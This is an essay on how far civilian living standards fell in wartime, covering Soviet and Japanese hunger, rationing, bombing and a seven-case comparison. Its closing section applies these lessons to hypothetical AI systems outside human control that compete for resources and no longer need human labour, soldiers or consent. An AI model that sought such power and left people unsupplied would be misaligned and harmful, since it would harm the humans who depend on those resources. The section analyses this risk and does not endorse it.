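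Heating was scarce because Germany had captured the Donets coalfield, and the remaining coal went first to factories and railways. Supplies of coal and electricity fell by a third between the first and second halves of 1941, and they fell further in 1942. Residents had to find their own firewood or live in the cold. The lack of hot water also spread disease. People in Kamensk-Uralskii could visit the bathhouse only once every 37 days, which gave the lice that carry typhus time to multiply.

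Filtzer used death registers from industrial regions far from the front to find out who died and why. Hessler describes two phases. From late 1941 through 1942, infant mortality rose sharply and more old and sick people died than before the war. Hunger, the long train journeys east, and epidemics of measles and typhus all contributed. In the second phase, which peaked in 1943 and 1944, the victims were mainly men aged 30 to 59, who died of starvation, often combined with tuberculosis.

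Filtzer groups starvation and tuberculosis because each made the other worse. A starving body can no longer contain an old tuberculosis infection, and the active disease then uses up energy and destroys the appetite. A doctor could write either "tuberculosis" or "dystrophy" on the death certificate, depending on what he noticed first. Together, the two accounted for most of the deaths above the 1940 level in every region Filtzer studied except Moscow in 1943 and 1944.

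Men in arms factories were dying even though their rations were among the largest, partly because they used far more energy. Industrial hours had risen from 48 a week before the invasion to about 55 in 1942. If a man doing heavy work needed 3,500 kilocalories a day and his ration gave 2,000, he had to find another 1,500, while a clerk who needed 2,300 and received 1,400 had to find 900. Many men probably also gave part of their food to their children. One young worker in a cotton factory soaked her clothes in cottonseed oil so that her family could suck it out when she got home.

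These findings contradict Harrison's statement, written before Filtzer's research appeared, that no Soviet city outside Leningrad suffered famine. His wider point still holds, since the towns never lost their bread supply as they had in 1917, and no other unoccupied city lost people at anything like Leningrad's rate. But the system that prevented a collapse still left many workers with too little to live on. Output was lowest in 1942, yet starvation among working men peaked later, after years of hunger had used up their physical reserves.

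### The labour camps

Prisoners had the least chance of finding extra food. Harrison reports that one in five prisoners in the Gulag, the Soviet camp system, died in 1942 from hunger, cold and overwork. Haynes puts wartime deaths in the camps at more than 600,000. That figure leaves out some prisoners whom the camps released when close to death.

Camp rations depended partly on output, so the weakest prisoners got less food and grew weaker, as happened in Falkenhahn's mines. Karlo Štajner, an Austrian communist who dug gravel at Norilsk in the Arctic, recalled that guards earned a bonus when his brigade met its quota. When it fell short, they drove the men back to camp through deep snow as punishment. The manager of the gravel pit often saved the men from this by signing for work they had not done.

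Harrison estimates that at least 2,000 civilians behind the front died prematurely on an average day in 1942, or some 730,000 in the year. That minimum is probably far too low. One in five prisoners died that year, roughly 300,000 people, and Leningrad lost several hundred thousand more. Together these deaths could account for nearly the whole estimate, but infants, old people and evacuees were also dying in the towns of the Urals and Siberia.

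## Japan, 1937–1945

When Japan went to war with China in July 1937, it was about as poor as the Soviet Union. *Health Shocks, Recovery and the First Thousand Days* (Schneider, Ogasawara and Cole, 2021) compares Japan's output per head in 1936 with that of Bangladesh in 2018. Almost 12 percent of Japanese babies died before their first birthday, and by a rough estimate 45 percent of children were stunted, meaning far too short for their age. People this close to subsistence had little to give up. Food supplies declined only somewhat before 1941, and the worst losses came in 1944 and 1945, after American submarines cut Japan off from most of the rice, oil and ore of its empire.

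### The surge of 1944

Japan's military burden in 1939 was 22 percent, about the same as Germany's. Harrison estimates that it reached only 33 percent in 1942 and 43 percent in 1943, then 76 percent in 1944. He attributes the delay to a lack of imports. Japan had to import most of its oil, iron ore and bauxite (aluminium ore), so closing a textile mill did not by itself allow it to build more aircraft.

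The government diverted resources from the civilian economy to the war. It turned textile mills into arms plants or scrapped their machines for metal, closed small shops, and put students and schoolgirls to work in factories. Tetsuji Okazaki, writing in Broadberry and Harrison, finds that Mitsubishi raised its aircraft output mainly by adding many more parts suppliers. Bombing and an earthquake then broke up this network. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) puts total industrial output in July 1945 at about 40 percent of its 1944 peak.

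The jump to 76 percent probably exaggerates what civilians lost in 1944. If Japan produced 100 units in 1943, the military took 43 and left 57. Output fell to about 97 units in 1944, so a 76 percent share would have taken 74 and left 23. Civilian uses would have fallen by 60 percent in a year, and no other evidence suggests a collapse on that scale before 1945. The military burden is measured at current prices, and Japan's armies in China and South-East Asia were spending money that was rapidly losing its value. That spending inflated the military total without taking an equal quantity of goods from Japanese households.

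### Two estimates of consumption

The American economist Jerome Cohen, who wrote the standard early account of Japan's war economy, estimated that consumption in 1945 was 78 percent of its 1937 level. Schneider and colleagues cite a much bleaker estimate, published by Koike in 2019, that urban households' real spending in 1945 was 30 percent of its 1940 level and rural households' was 60 to 70 percent. If urban and rural households each accounted for about half of spending in 1940, the total fell by a little over half in five years. Koike concludes that consumption per person had fallen to its level of 1875–80.

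Price controls may explain much of the gap between the two. By 1945 families were buying much of their food illegally, at many times the official price, so an index based on official prices overstates how much they bought, as it does for the Soviet Union.

The calorie estimates allow a rough check. Average food intake in 1945 was about a fifth below its prewar level. If food made up half of consumption before the war, Cohen's index implies that everything else fell by only about a quarter. That is very hard to believe, because Japan had almost stopped making civilian cloth and had lost much of its urban housing. Koike's estimate is probably nearer the truth. It implies that nearly everything except food disappeared, which is a little too bleak for the countryside but close to what people in the burned cities experienced.

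### Why the food ran short

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the average Japanese person ate about 2,000 kilocalories a day, compared with 3,400 for the average American. Imports supplied only 19 percent of Japan's calories, whereas Britain imported about 70 percent of its food. But Japan depended on a few sea routes for its imports, while Britain could buy from most of the world.

Most of Japan's imported rice came from its colonies, Korea and Taiwan. A severe drought in Korea in 1939 cut deliveries, and Japan turned to Indochina, Thailand and Burma to make up the difference. These countries had rice to spare, but it had to travel thousands of kilometres through waters that American submarines began to patrol in strength in 1943. The army and navy had also taken over many merchant ships to supply their own forces.

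Japan began the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping and built or captured about 4 million more. By August 1945 the Allies had sunk or disabled nearly 9 million tons, more than half of it by submarine. From the spring of 1945 American bombers also dropped about 12,000 mines in harbours and straits, including those that ships from Korea and Manchuria had to use. Rice imports that year were a tenth of their prewar level.

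Soybean supplies held up much better. Japan imported more soybeans from Manchuria as the war went on, partly because the voyage was short. Soy is rich in protein, so protein intake barely fell even as calories did. But only 16 percent of the protein came from animals, and about three quarters of that was fish, at a time when fishermen were losing boats, fuel and safe waters.

Japanese farmers could not make up for the missing rice. Japan had to feed more than half as many people as the United States from 3 percent as much arable land, and its farmers used more labour and fertilizer per field than farmers anywhere else. The army drafted the young men, and making explosives used up nitrogen that farmers needed for fertilizer, as it had in Germany in the First World War. Phosphate, another fertilizer, came largely from overseas.

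The loss of imports could account for almost the whole decline in the national diet. Imports had supplied about 380 of the 2,000 kilocalories in the average person's daily diet, and average intake in the summer of 1945 was 320 kilocalories lower than before Pearl Harbor. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because Japan was still receiving soybeans and was growing less food itself. But Schneider and colleagues also find that the loss of imported rice was the main cause and that domestic production fell only somewhat.

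Farmers harvested the very poor 1945 rice crop in autumn, after Japan had surrendered, so it affected the following year's food supply and does not help explain hunger during the war. Bombing destroyed little food directly. The 221,000 tons that burned came to about 3 kilograms per person, or nine days of an adult's staple ration.

The shortage of ships also harmed the countries that grew the rice. A famine in northern Vietnam in 1944–45 killed between several hundred thousand and two million people. Japanese and French officials had requisitioned rice there, and American attacks on coastal shipping and railways made it hard to bring more from the south. On Java, which Japan also occupied, famine killed between 3 and 5 percent of the population. Both famines were far deadlier than hunger in Japan.

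### Rations and meals

The government began rationing rice in the six largest cities in April 1941 and extended the system to the whole country by July 1942. The ordinary adult ration was 330 grams a day, about 1,150 kilocalories. Heavy laborers and miners received more, and so did farmers, who kept part of their own crop. Officials raised the ration for children aged 3 to 14 during the war, but children's staple rations still covered only 35 to 50 percent of the energy a typical child uses.

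The ration stayed at 330 grams for most of the war partly because officials changed what counted as rice. They first mixed in wheat and barley, then potatoes and sweet potatoes, each in an amount meant to match the calories of the rice it replaced. This made people poorer, because families had been buying potatoes and barley to eat alongside their rice, and these foods became harder to buy separately once they were part of the ration. In the last months of the war the government could no longer supply even this mixture in full and cut the ration to 301 grams.

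Officials also began to serve some of the workers' extra food in factories instead of issuing it to their households. This helped output but hurt families, because Japanese workers could not take these meals home, whereas a German miner's wife could divide his supplement among the children.

The table combines several estimates of what people ate: those reported by Schneider and colleagues, those of the Bombing Survey, and two city averages from a Utah State University online exhibit that quotes the Survey.

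| Estimate | Period | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| National supply (Schneider and colleagues) | 1920s and 1930s | about 2,325 |
| | 1941 | 2,105 |
| | 1945 | 1,793 |
| | 1955 | 2,217 |
| National average (Bombing Survey) | before Pearl Harbor | about 2,000 |
| | 1944 | about 1,900 |
| | summer 1945 | about 1,680 |
| Household budgets, Kyoto (lowest of six cities) | July 1945 | 1,677 |
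| Household budgets, Yamaguchi (highest of six) | July 1945 | 2,026 |
| City average, Nagoya (Utah State University) | 1944 | 1,354 |
| City average, Tokyo (Utah State University) | 1945 | 1,405 |

Both national series fall by about 15 percent between 1941 and 1945. The national averages are harder to reconcile with the city figures. People ate better in the countryside than in the towns, so the national average for the summer of 1945 ought to be well above the figure for Kyoto, but the two are almost identical. The household budgets probably included food that the national estimates missed, such as rice that farmers hid from the collectors and sold privately. The very low averages for Tokyo and Nagoya may also leave out some of this food.

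A study of illegal buying in 1944 by the Institute for Science of Labour, a Japanese research body, found that households bought 0.5 to 9 percent of their staple foods on the black market, but 10 to 69 percent of their vegetables, fish and meat. By July 1945, in the six cities with household budget data, food from outside the ration supplied 16 to 36 percent of calories and 21 to 49 percent of protein. Townspeople took trains to nearby villages and bought food from farmers with cash or clothes, which gave a small town among farms, such as Yamaguchi, an advantage over a large city.

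These trips took a great deal of labour from the war economy. In postwar interviews for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947), about two in five workers admitted to missing more than 14 days of work in 1945. Sickness was the most common reason, followed by the need to provide for their families. Factories lost 20 percent of working hours in 1944 and over 40 percent in July 1945, for all reasons including air-raid alerts.

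### Effects on health and growth

According to the Utah State exhibit, the Survey found that every urban resident had lost weight. That can hardly be true of everyone, since some residents dealt in food, but it suggests that nearly everyone the investigators asked had lost weight. The Survey's summary report also describes a major increase in tuberculosis and in beriberi, a disease of the nerves and heart caused by a lack of vitamin B1, but gives no rates for either. The rise in tuberculosis fits the experience of other countries. The rise in beriberi is more doubtful, because the government had banned fully polished rice in 1939, and polishing removes most of the vitamin B1 from rice.

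Medical care also collapsed. The number of doctors available to civilians fell from 67,612 in 1941 to 11,136 in 1944. The army had first claim on medicine, and dysentery and typhoid spread.

The clearest figures on starvation come from Matsuzawa Hospital, a psychiatric hospital in Tokyo. The share of its patients who died rose from 13.6 percent in 1943 to 40.9 percent in 1945, and doctors attributed 62 percent of the 1945 deaths to undernutrition. These figures suggest that about a quarter of the patients died of undernutrition that year, up from 5 to 6 percent in 1943. Like asylum patients in France, they could not supplement the official food supply, so their death rate is a rough measure of how inadequate that supply was.

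#### Schoolchildren's heights

To study how the war affected children, Schneider and colleagues collected over 80,000 average heights of pupils aged 6 to 19, by age and sex, from all 47 Japanese prefectures between 1929 and 2015. Simply comparing children of the same age before and after the war would be misleading, because hungry children reach puberty late. Boys grow about 8 centimetres a year at the peak of the adolescent growth spurt, so a six-month delay can make a 14-year-old 4 centimetres shorter than he would have been, even if he later catches up fully.

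They therefore used a growth model that separates how tall children are, when their growth spurt comes and how quickly they mature. No measurements exist for the years between 1939 and 1948. Children born in 1931–33 appear in the data only before that gap, and children born in 1934–36 only after it. They used the model to project how the older group would have grown without the war, and compared this projection with the younger group's growth. They also adjusted for differences between the groups in infant mortality, local food output, clean water and other conditions at birth.

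By this comparison, the war made boys 3.0 centimetres and girls 1.7 centimetres shorter as adults, and delayed their growth spurts by about half a year. These losses amounted to between a quarter and a third of the whole change in Japanese growth over the twentieth century. Boys may have lost more because they did heavier work, or because mothers whose husbands were away gave daughters a fairer share of the food.

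The estimates are less certain than the sample size suggests. The older group was last measured in 1939, at ages 6 to 8, so its adult height had to be extrapolated over many years. The younger group was between 12 and 16 when officials measured it in 1948–50, and some of these children may have caught up later. The gap in the data also makes it impossible to separate the effects of wartime hunger from those of hunger in 1946 and 1947. The direction of the result is secure, because children in nearly every prefecture were affected. Schneider and colleagues also take this wide spread as evidence that sharing civilian food more evenly among the regions would not have ended the shortage.

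Younger children recovered after diets improved in the 1950s and schools began serving milk. Those born during the war grew up at least as tall as the model predicts they would have been without it. Wartime Japan had given pregnant women extra brown rice, sugar and milk, and reserved some milk for infants whose mothers could not breastfeed, but supplies were small. Better food after the war probably helped more.

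### Fire raids and worn-out clothes

American bombers dropped about 161,000 tons of bombs on Japan, less than an eighth of what the Allies dropped on Germany, and did comparable damage. Japanese houses were mostly wooden and stood close together. On the night of 9 March 1945, incendiary bombs burned nearly 40 square kilometres of Tokyo. By August the raids had destroyed about 40 percent of the built-up area of 66 cities and some 2.5 million buildings. Japanese officials had pulled down another 615,000 to make firebreaks, about a fifth of all the buildings lost. The firebreaks rarely stopped the fires, because the bombs fell on both sides, but they gave people escape routes.

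About 30 percent of the urban population lost their homes. More than 8.5 million people left the cities, and most of them moved in with relatives or strangers in the countryside, where they added to the demand for food. The evacuees included 1.3 million schoolchildren. Children who stayed with relatives may have eaten better than they had at home, but many who went in school groups remembered being hungry, especially towards the end.

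Clothing was already scarce before the raids. Japan had been the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth in the 1930s, but it imported all its raw cotton. The substitute, a fibre made from wood pulp, wore out quickly and did not survive much washing. When clothes rationing began in February 1942, city residents received 100 points a year and rural residents 80, and a man's three-piece suit took 50. In 1944 the government cut the allowance to 50 points for people under 30 and 40 for everyone else, and shops often had no clothes to sell.

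The raids then destroyed about 1.7 billion square metres of textiles, or some 23 square metres per person. Part of this may have been military stock, but it would have been enough to give everyone several new sets of clothes. Many families who fled the fires owned only what they were wearing.

### Was mass famine close?

Japan surrendered in August 1945 with a hungry population, a depleted merchant fleet and a failing rice crop. Some historians who think the atomic bombs were unnecessary have argued that mass starvation would soon have forced the government to give up, often citing the Bombing Survey as their main authority. Its morale report estimates that Japan would probably have surrendered before 1 November, and certainly by the end of the year, even without the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack. But the Survey based this estimate on bombing, economic collapse and the politics of the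 ruling group as well as on food, so the estimate does not predict famine.

Famine was unlikely before November 1945 because of the timing of the rice harvest. Food was shortest in late summer, just before the new crop, and even then average intake was close to 1,700 kilocalories per person per day. Even a bad harvest would have brought some relief for several months. The 1945 crop was about 5.9 million tons, roughly two thirds of normal, and the missing third would have supplied about 400 kilocalories per person per day. That shortage would have been most dangerous in the spring and summer of 1946, when the crop was running out.

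Conditions in 1946 provide an imperfect test. Food from the empire had stopped, and millions of soldiers and settlers were returning from overseas. In the autumn of 1945 the finance minister warned that ten million people might starve. The American occupation authorities kept the ration at its low wartime level and struggled to deliver even that. In December 1945 the ration system supplied only 55 percent of the food that people ate. *World War II Japan*, a page on an online history site, describes a woman in Tokyo collecting a ration of 297 grams a day in July 1946, which provided about 1,040 kilocalories. *Short History of Epidemiology for Noninfectious Diseases in Japan. Part 3* (Aoki, 2008) reports that most of the population suffered from some nutritional disorder after the surrender.

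People did starve, but far fewer than predicted. Yoshida Shigeru, who became prime minister in May 1946, recalled that his government had asked for 4.5 million tons of imported food to prevent mass deaths and had received about 700,000. When General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the occupation, complained about the quality of Japanese statistics, Yoshida replied that with better statistics Japan would never have started the war. The official figures probably understated the food supply, because farmers had good reason to under-report their crops.

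The imports mattered, even though 700,000 tons of grain spread over the whole population for a year would have supplied only about 90 kilocalories per person a day. The same amount was enough to give 25 million city people their full ration for three months, and the need was greatest in the cities during the summer of 1946. The official death rate for 1947 was 14.6 per thousand, below its prewar level. New vaccines and insecticides had helped lower it, and some of the weakest people had already died, but a mass famine would normally have left clearer traces.

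If the war had continued, Japan would have faced the same harvest without American grain and probably with fewer trains. The railways still worked fairly well in August 1945, and bombers were only beginning to attack them. The Survey calculated that about 650 bomber sorties against 19 bridges and stretches of line, two tunnels and a ferry route could have divided the country into isolated zones and stopped most food from reaching the cities. Millions of people had already left the cities for places closer to the farms, which would have saved some of them. Those still in the cities could not have lived on the black market if neither they nor the food could travel. The large cities would therefore probably have had a famine by the spring of 1946, if the government had held out that long.

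Hunger alone might not have ended the war sooner, partly because the men who decided when to surrender were not living on 301 grams of rice a day. In the Survey's interviews, 64 percent of people remembered reaching a point where they felt unable to go on. About a quarter of those blamed shortages of food and other goods, and more blamed the air raids. But they tried to keep their own families alive and did not organize a revolt. In the Survey's view, most would have gone on passively to their deaths if the Emperor had ordered it.

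## What decided how far civilian living standards fell

Japan's recorded military burden in 1944 was higher than the Soviet Union's at its peak, yet far fewer Japanese than Soviet civilians died of hunger during the war. The table compares all seven cases. Figures marked F are firm, meaning they rest on good records or on estimates that broadly agree. Figures marked W are weak, meaning they depend on disputed assumptions or cover only part of the population.

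| Case | Peak military burden | Change in output | Net imports (% of output or income) | Consumption per head | Lowest average calories a day | Housing | Hunger deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1941–45 | 45%, 1944 (F) | +87%, 1938–44 (F) | −6%, 1944 (F) | about level, 1941–44 (W) | about 3,400, with no known fall (W) | crowding in war towns (F) | none known (F) |
| Britain, 1939–45 | 55%, 1943 (F) | +27%, 1938–43 (F) | +17%, 1940 (F) | −16%, 1938–44 (F) | 2,800 (F) | perhaps one family in five in a patched-up bombed house, 1942 (F) | none visible in death rates (F) |
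| Germany, 1939–45 | 70%, 1943 (F) | +21%, 1938–43 (F) | +17%, 1942 (W) | −20 to −27%, 1938–44 (W) | 2,800 until mid-1944, then lower (W) | two fifths of urban housing in the west lost (F) | few before 1945 outside asylums and camps (W) |
| Japan, 1937–45 | 76%, 1944 (W) | +12%, 1938–44 (F) | no estimate; rice imports down 90% by 1945 (F) | −22% to more than −50% by 1945 (W) | 1,680–1,790, 1945 (W) | 30% of townspeople lost their homes (F) | no total, but no mass famine (W) |
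| Soviet Union, 1941–45 | 61%, 1942–43 (W) | −34%, 1940–42 (F) | +5%, 1942; +10%, 1943 (W) | −40%, 1940–43 (W) | no sound average | −20%, including lost territory (W) | over 1 million (W) |
| Germany, 1914–18 | over 50% (W) | −20 to −25% (W) | no estimate; total imports down over 60% by 1918 (F) | no sound estimate | perhaps 1,500–1,800, 1917 (W) | little destroyed (F) | 400,000–800,000 (W) |
| German-ruled Europe | France paid Germany about half its output, 1943 (W) | France: −40 to −50% (W) | large outflow (F) | France: −58%, 1938–45 (W) | 1,125 in the Warsaw ghetto, 1941 (W) | no overall figure | about 3 million or more (W) |

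Much of the table's row for German-ruled Europe describes France, because the region was never a single economy. The French consumption figure comes from *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870*, an NBER summary of work by the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa. The output figure for Germany in the First World War comes from Harrison (2004), *Why the Rich Won*.

In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) found 95 occasions in 24 countries when consumption per head fell by at least 10 percent. The average fall was a little over a fifth. Britain's wartime loss was smaller than both that average and the 21 percent that Americans lost between 1929 and 1933. Germany's loss in the Second World War was about average, while the Soviet loss was nearly twice the average and the French loss nearly three times.

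### The military burden is a poor guide

The burden was related to the loss of consumption, but it predicts the size of the loss badly. The United States had the lowest burden and the smallest loss, and Japan may have had the highest of both. But Germany's burden was nine percentage points higher than the Soviet Union's, and German civilians lost only half to two thirds as much consumption. In the United States the burden rose from 11 percent in 1941 to over 40 percent in 1944, while consumption hardly changed. France had almost no army of its own after 1940, and its people lost more than half their consumption.

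A country's output minus its military spending is a better guide. The table shows this figure, calculated from Harrison's estimates of both.

| Case | Output left after military spending | Consumption per head |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1938–44 | +4% | +2 to +16% since 1939 |
| Britain, 1938–43 | −39% | −16% by 1944 |
| Germany, 1938–43 | −56% | −20 to −27% by 1944 |
| Soviet Union, 1940–42 | −69% | −40% |

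The four countries rank in the same order in both columns. British, German and Soviet civilians lost much less than the first column suggests because of net imports, smaller civilian populations and cuts to investment. The calculation is rough because the burdens are percentages of slightly different totals. Japan is missing because the figure for its 1944 burden is too unreliable.

### Output, outside supplies and income

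Changes in output explain more of the difference in average losses than any other single factor. Output grew in the United States, Britain and wartime Nazi Germany, and fell by a third in the Soviet Union and by more in France. Part of the reason is that American factories had idle workers to hire, while the Soviet Union lost much of its farmland and industry to an invader.

Germany is the best test of how much outside supplies mattered, because the Allies blockaded it in both wars. Germans ate far better in the Second World War than in the First, at least until the summer of 1944, largely because they drew on food and labour from conquered countries. Better preparation also helped, but it could not have replaced that food and labour.

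Britain and Japan show that losing imports was more dangerous than depending on them. Britain relied on imported food far more than Japan did, but it kept its sea routes open, while Japan did not. The Allies also had more places to buy from. Harrison estimates that the neutral countries within reach of Germany and Italy produced less than three fifths as much as those that traded mainly with the Allies.

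Germany made up for this by conquest. It took 30 to 40 percent of national output from France, the Netherlands, Norway and the Czech lands, and a much smaller share from the farming regions further east. This supported German living standards by lowering those of other Europeans. Supplying Lend-Lease did much less harm to the United States, because American output was growing so fast.

Outside supplies cannot explain how the Soviet Union got through 1942, when they were still small.

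Prewar income affected how much people could lose before they starved. American output per head would have had to fall by 65 percent to reach the Soviet level of 1938. Higher income also gave governments more room for mistakes. Harrison quotes a German minister who complained in 1917 that new arms factories stood idle for lack of coal and workers, and American officers who warned of much the same problem in 1942. The waste hastened Germany's economic decline but was only a minor setback for the United States.

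But higher income did not protect civilians from an occupier. France's output per head in 1938 was nearly twice Japan's, yet the French probably lost a larger share of their consumption than the Japanese did.

### Why poor economies tend to disintegrate

Harrison argues that poor countries' economies tend to collapse under heavy attack, however large the countries are, because their agriculture is vulnerable. Farms lose labour to the army, and peasants keep their food because money buys so little, as happened in Germany after 1914. Harrison compares these peasants to a neutral country with no reason to trade with a customer who can no longer pay. Towns then go hungry even if the harvest is adequate. Poor governments also have fewer officials, railways and banks to find and move food.

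In the First World War the economies of Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany collapsed in that order, the poorest first. France, which also had many peasants, began to collapse too, but Broadberry and Harrison find that Allied support stopped the decline. In 1937 China had more people, land and output than Japan but only a third of the income per head, and its economy disintegrated when Japan attacked.

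In *Why the Rich Won*, Harrison tested the link between income and wartime output on 20 cases from the two world wars. Prewar income, with an allowance for differences between the wars, accounts for about three fifths of the variation. He estimates that if one country had twice the income of another, the percentage change in its output would be about 23 points better.

When Harrison also allows for distance from the fighting, the effect of income shrinks to about a quarter of its size and is no longer statistically significant. Several of the richest countries, including the United States, Australia and New Zealand, were far from most of the fighting, so the figures cannot separate the effect of income from the effect of distance.

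There is better evidence that rich governments could divert resources to war more quickly. Harrison compared 14 cases by how much government or military spending rose, as a share of output, in the first full year of fighting. After adjusting for distance and the Soviet economic system, he found that a doubling of a country's income was associated with an additional rise of about 19 percentage points. A rich state could therefore take more from its civilians before its economy broke down, although they also had more to spare.

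#### The Soviet exception

The Soviet Union was one of the poorest great powers, yet it moved 44 percent of its output from civilian to military use in two years, more than any other. In the first full year of fighting, its military share of output rose about 31 percentage points more than Harrison's estimates would predict for a market economy with the same income. The sample includes no other command economy, so this difference does not explain why the Soviet Union was unusual.

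He also estimates that Soviet output fell about 32 points more than the country's income and location would predict, although this figure is imprecise. This suggests that central planning made a difference by letting the government keep control of what was left of the economy, not by preventing damage, much of which came from the loss of territory.

Harrison argues that the Soviet economy avoided collapse mainly because collective farming kept peasants from withholding grain as they had in the First World War. The country's size, American aid, patriotism and coercion also helped.

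Harrison's *The USSR and Total War* uses a model of individual choices to study when a war economy is likely to collapse, and how Stalin, Hitler and Roosevelt could have affected the outcome in 1942. Individual choices matter because workers who expect the bread supply to fail may leave the factory to look for food, and if enough of them leave, the supply fails sooner. Stalin's penalties made it riskier to leave, and American aid made the bread supply less likely to fail. Hitler's treatment of prisoners gave people little reason to hope that surrender would save them.

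### Usefulness and political standing

Income, output and imports help explain how much a country's average civilian lost, but they don't explain why some people starved while others nearby did not. To explain that, we need to know whether the rulers needed people's labour and cared what happened to them.

The value of people's labour explains Soviet rations fairly well, since adult dependants received much less bread than office staff with similar needs. It explains much less in Britain, where pensioners contributed almost nothing to war production but received the same basic rations as other adults, and infants got priority for milk. Infants might later become workers or soldiers, so pensioners are better evidence that political standing could protect people who were of almost no use to the war effort.

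Britain also had far more food than the Soviet Union, so protecting its pensioners required relatively little sacrifice. But a well-supplied country could still starve people. German asylum patients died on starvation diets while the average German civilian ate nearly as much as before the war. The British government protected pensioners at home but released few ships to relieve the famine in Bengal, whose rural labourers had far less political influence in London than the pensioners did.

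Being useful protected civilians only if rulers had to feed them to get their work, or if the civilians could withhold something the rulers wanted. Soviet collective farmers were useful, but the state could take their harvest without giving them rations. German farmers in 1917 and many Japanese farmers in 1945 ate better than townspeople because they still controlled much of their crop.

In the autumn of 1941, Soviet prisoners of war were of no use to Germany, had no standing, and could not find food for themselves. Far fewer died each month after Germany decided to use them as workers. Monthly deaths also fell because fewer prisoners were left and the cold and typhus of the first winter had passed. French asylum patients were nearly as helpless until the government granted them extra food.

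On this evidence, political standing protected people better than usefulness did. British pensioners survived without doing war work, while the Nazi regime murdered skilled Jewish workers whom its army wanted to keep.

### Three limits on what governments could take

The lowest limit is physiological, the minimum food and warmth people need to avoid wasting away and dying. Food fell below this minimum in Leningrad, the Warsaw ghetto and the camps for Soviet prisoners, and for many Soviet factory workers in 1943 and 1944. The limit restrains rulers only if they want the people affected to stay alive.

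A government that needs people's work reaches a limit sooner, at the point where taking more from civilians reduces output by more than it frees for the war. The Soviet Union passed this limit when it mobilized excessively in 1942. Harrison estimates that Britain could sustain at most about one soldier for every one worker in the defence industries and two in the civilian economy. With more soldiers than that, either the soldiers would have lacked weapons or the workers would have lacked necessities. Churchill capped the ground forces at 2 million in March 1941 and later raised the cap to 2.4 million. Germany passed its limit in 1944, when the army began conscripting armaments workers.

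Rulers may stop cutting living standards earlier still because they fear revolt. Fear of a revolution like that of 1918 best explains why the Nazi government restored the bread ration in October 1942. British ministers also worried about morale, but they expected discontent and poor work rather than revolution. Revolt was a real danger, since hunger in the towns had helped to bring down the tsar in 1917. It constrained the Soviet and Japanese governments less in the Second World War. Soviet police and courts made organized protest almost impossible, though workers could still run away. Hungry Japanese civilians concentrated on feeding their families.

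The United States did not come close to any of these limits. It never had to order civilians into industrial jobs, and what voters and businesses would accept probably limited its mobilization more than scarcity did.

The same government could let living standards fall further for some people than for others. In 1942 the German government fed its own workers because it feared what they would do if they went hungry, and it fed foreign labourers mainly for the work it could get from them. Neither reason applied to asylum patients, so nothing stopped the government from starving them.

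### What seven cases cannot prove

Seven cases are too few to separate five explanations, especially when the explanations overlap. The United States was rich and far from the fighting, had spare workers and held elections. The Soviet Union was a poor dictatorship that Germany invaded. Any one of these differences could explain part of the gap in how their civilians fared. The cases are also not independent. Two of them are German, Germany ruled the territory in a third, and some of what German households gained came from French and Ukrainian households.

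The table lacks several useful comparisons. No rich country in it lost a third of its output to invasion while its own government kept control of the rest, so we cannot tell how much a higher income would have helped Soviet civilians. Nor did any democracy in the table run so short of food that it had to choose between feeding its soldiers and feeding its pensioners. Britain had enough bread and potatoes, so its treatment of old people doesn't show what it would have done if ships had stopped bringing food.

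The pattern may also be limited to a short period. Broadberry and Harrison argue that before 1914 most economies were too poor, and their governments too inefficient, to put half of national income into a war. After 1945, nuclear weapons gave countries enormous destructive power for a few billion dollars. A war that needs fewer workers and less output would place different demands on civilians and give rulers different reasons to keep them fed.

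## Would rival AI systems have reasons to keep humans supplied?

Wartime governments fed civilians because they needed workers and soldiers, feared revolt, felt some loyalty to their own people or had to obey the law. These reasons might not apply if AI systems that humans do not control competed for power or resources, individually or in groups. Nobody has observed such a rivalry, so researchers reason from economics and from examples of states that depend little on their citizens.

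Much of their work concerns an earlier stage, when people still own the AI systems or elect the governments that use them. The danger to human supplies is easiest to see later, when the AI systems themselves control the mines, power stations, factories and weapons.

### Which wartime reasons would still apply

In 1942 the Soviet Union took so much from its civilian economy that it put war production at risk. An AI group with no human workers would not face that risk. People might still find work, because an employer can gain by hiring someone who is worse at every task but less so at some than at others. Economists call this comparative advantage, but it does not guarantee a living wage. If the land and energy that keep one person alive could instead run machines that do the work of ten, an employer who feeds that person gives up nine people's work. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors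 arrived, but the work of most horses was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

Rulers' need for soldiers has also protected civilians. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that soldiers and police can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow a government, so rulers cannot do too much harm to the people their security forces come from. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites a much older example from research by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Autonomous weapons could reverse this change, since a ruler would need hardly any soldiers.

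The Nazi government restored the bread ration in October 1942 because it feared revolt. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help states detect unrest and stop it early, and Drago and Laine add that cheap drones could defeat an armed uprising. Strikes would achieve nothing if nobody needed the strikers back at work. People could still sabotage power lines and data centres, but that threat would weaken as defences improved.

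Laws restrain rulers only if judges, officials and police apply them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems will come to draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to use. Rival AI groups might still want property rules to avoid constant fighting among themselves, and those rules could also protect what humans own. That protection would last only as long as taking human property made the other AI groups' property less secure.

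A government's loyalty to its people is a different reason to supply them, because it does not depend on their usefulness. British pensioners did almost no war work and still received the basic rations. Automation does not remove this reason, but whether it applies to AI systems depends on their goals.

### Governments that do not need their people

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their money from oil or minerals instead of from their citizens' work. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organizations' hold on power. Once AI earns the money, they argue, spending on schools and clinics brings no return. They call the result the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that has left many oil-rich countries with poor citizens.

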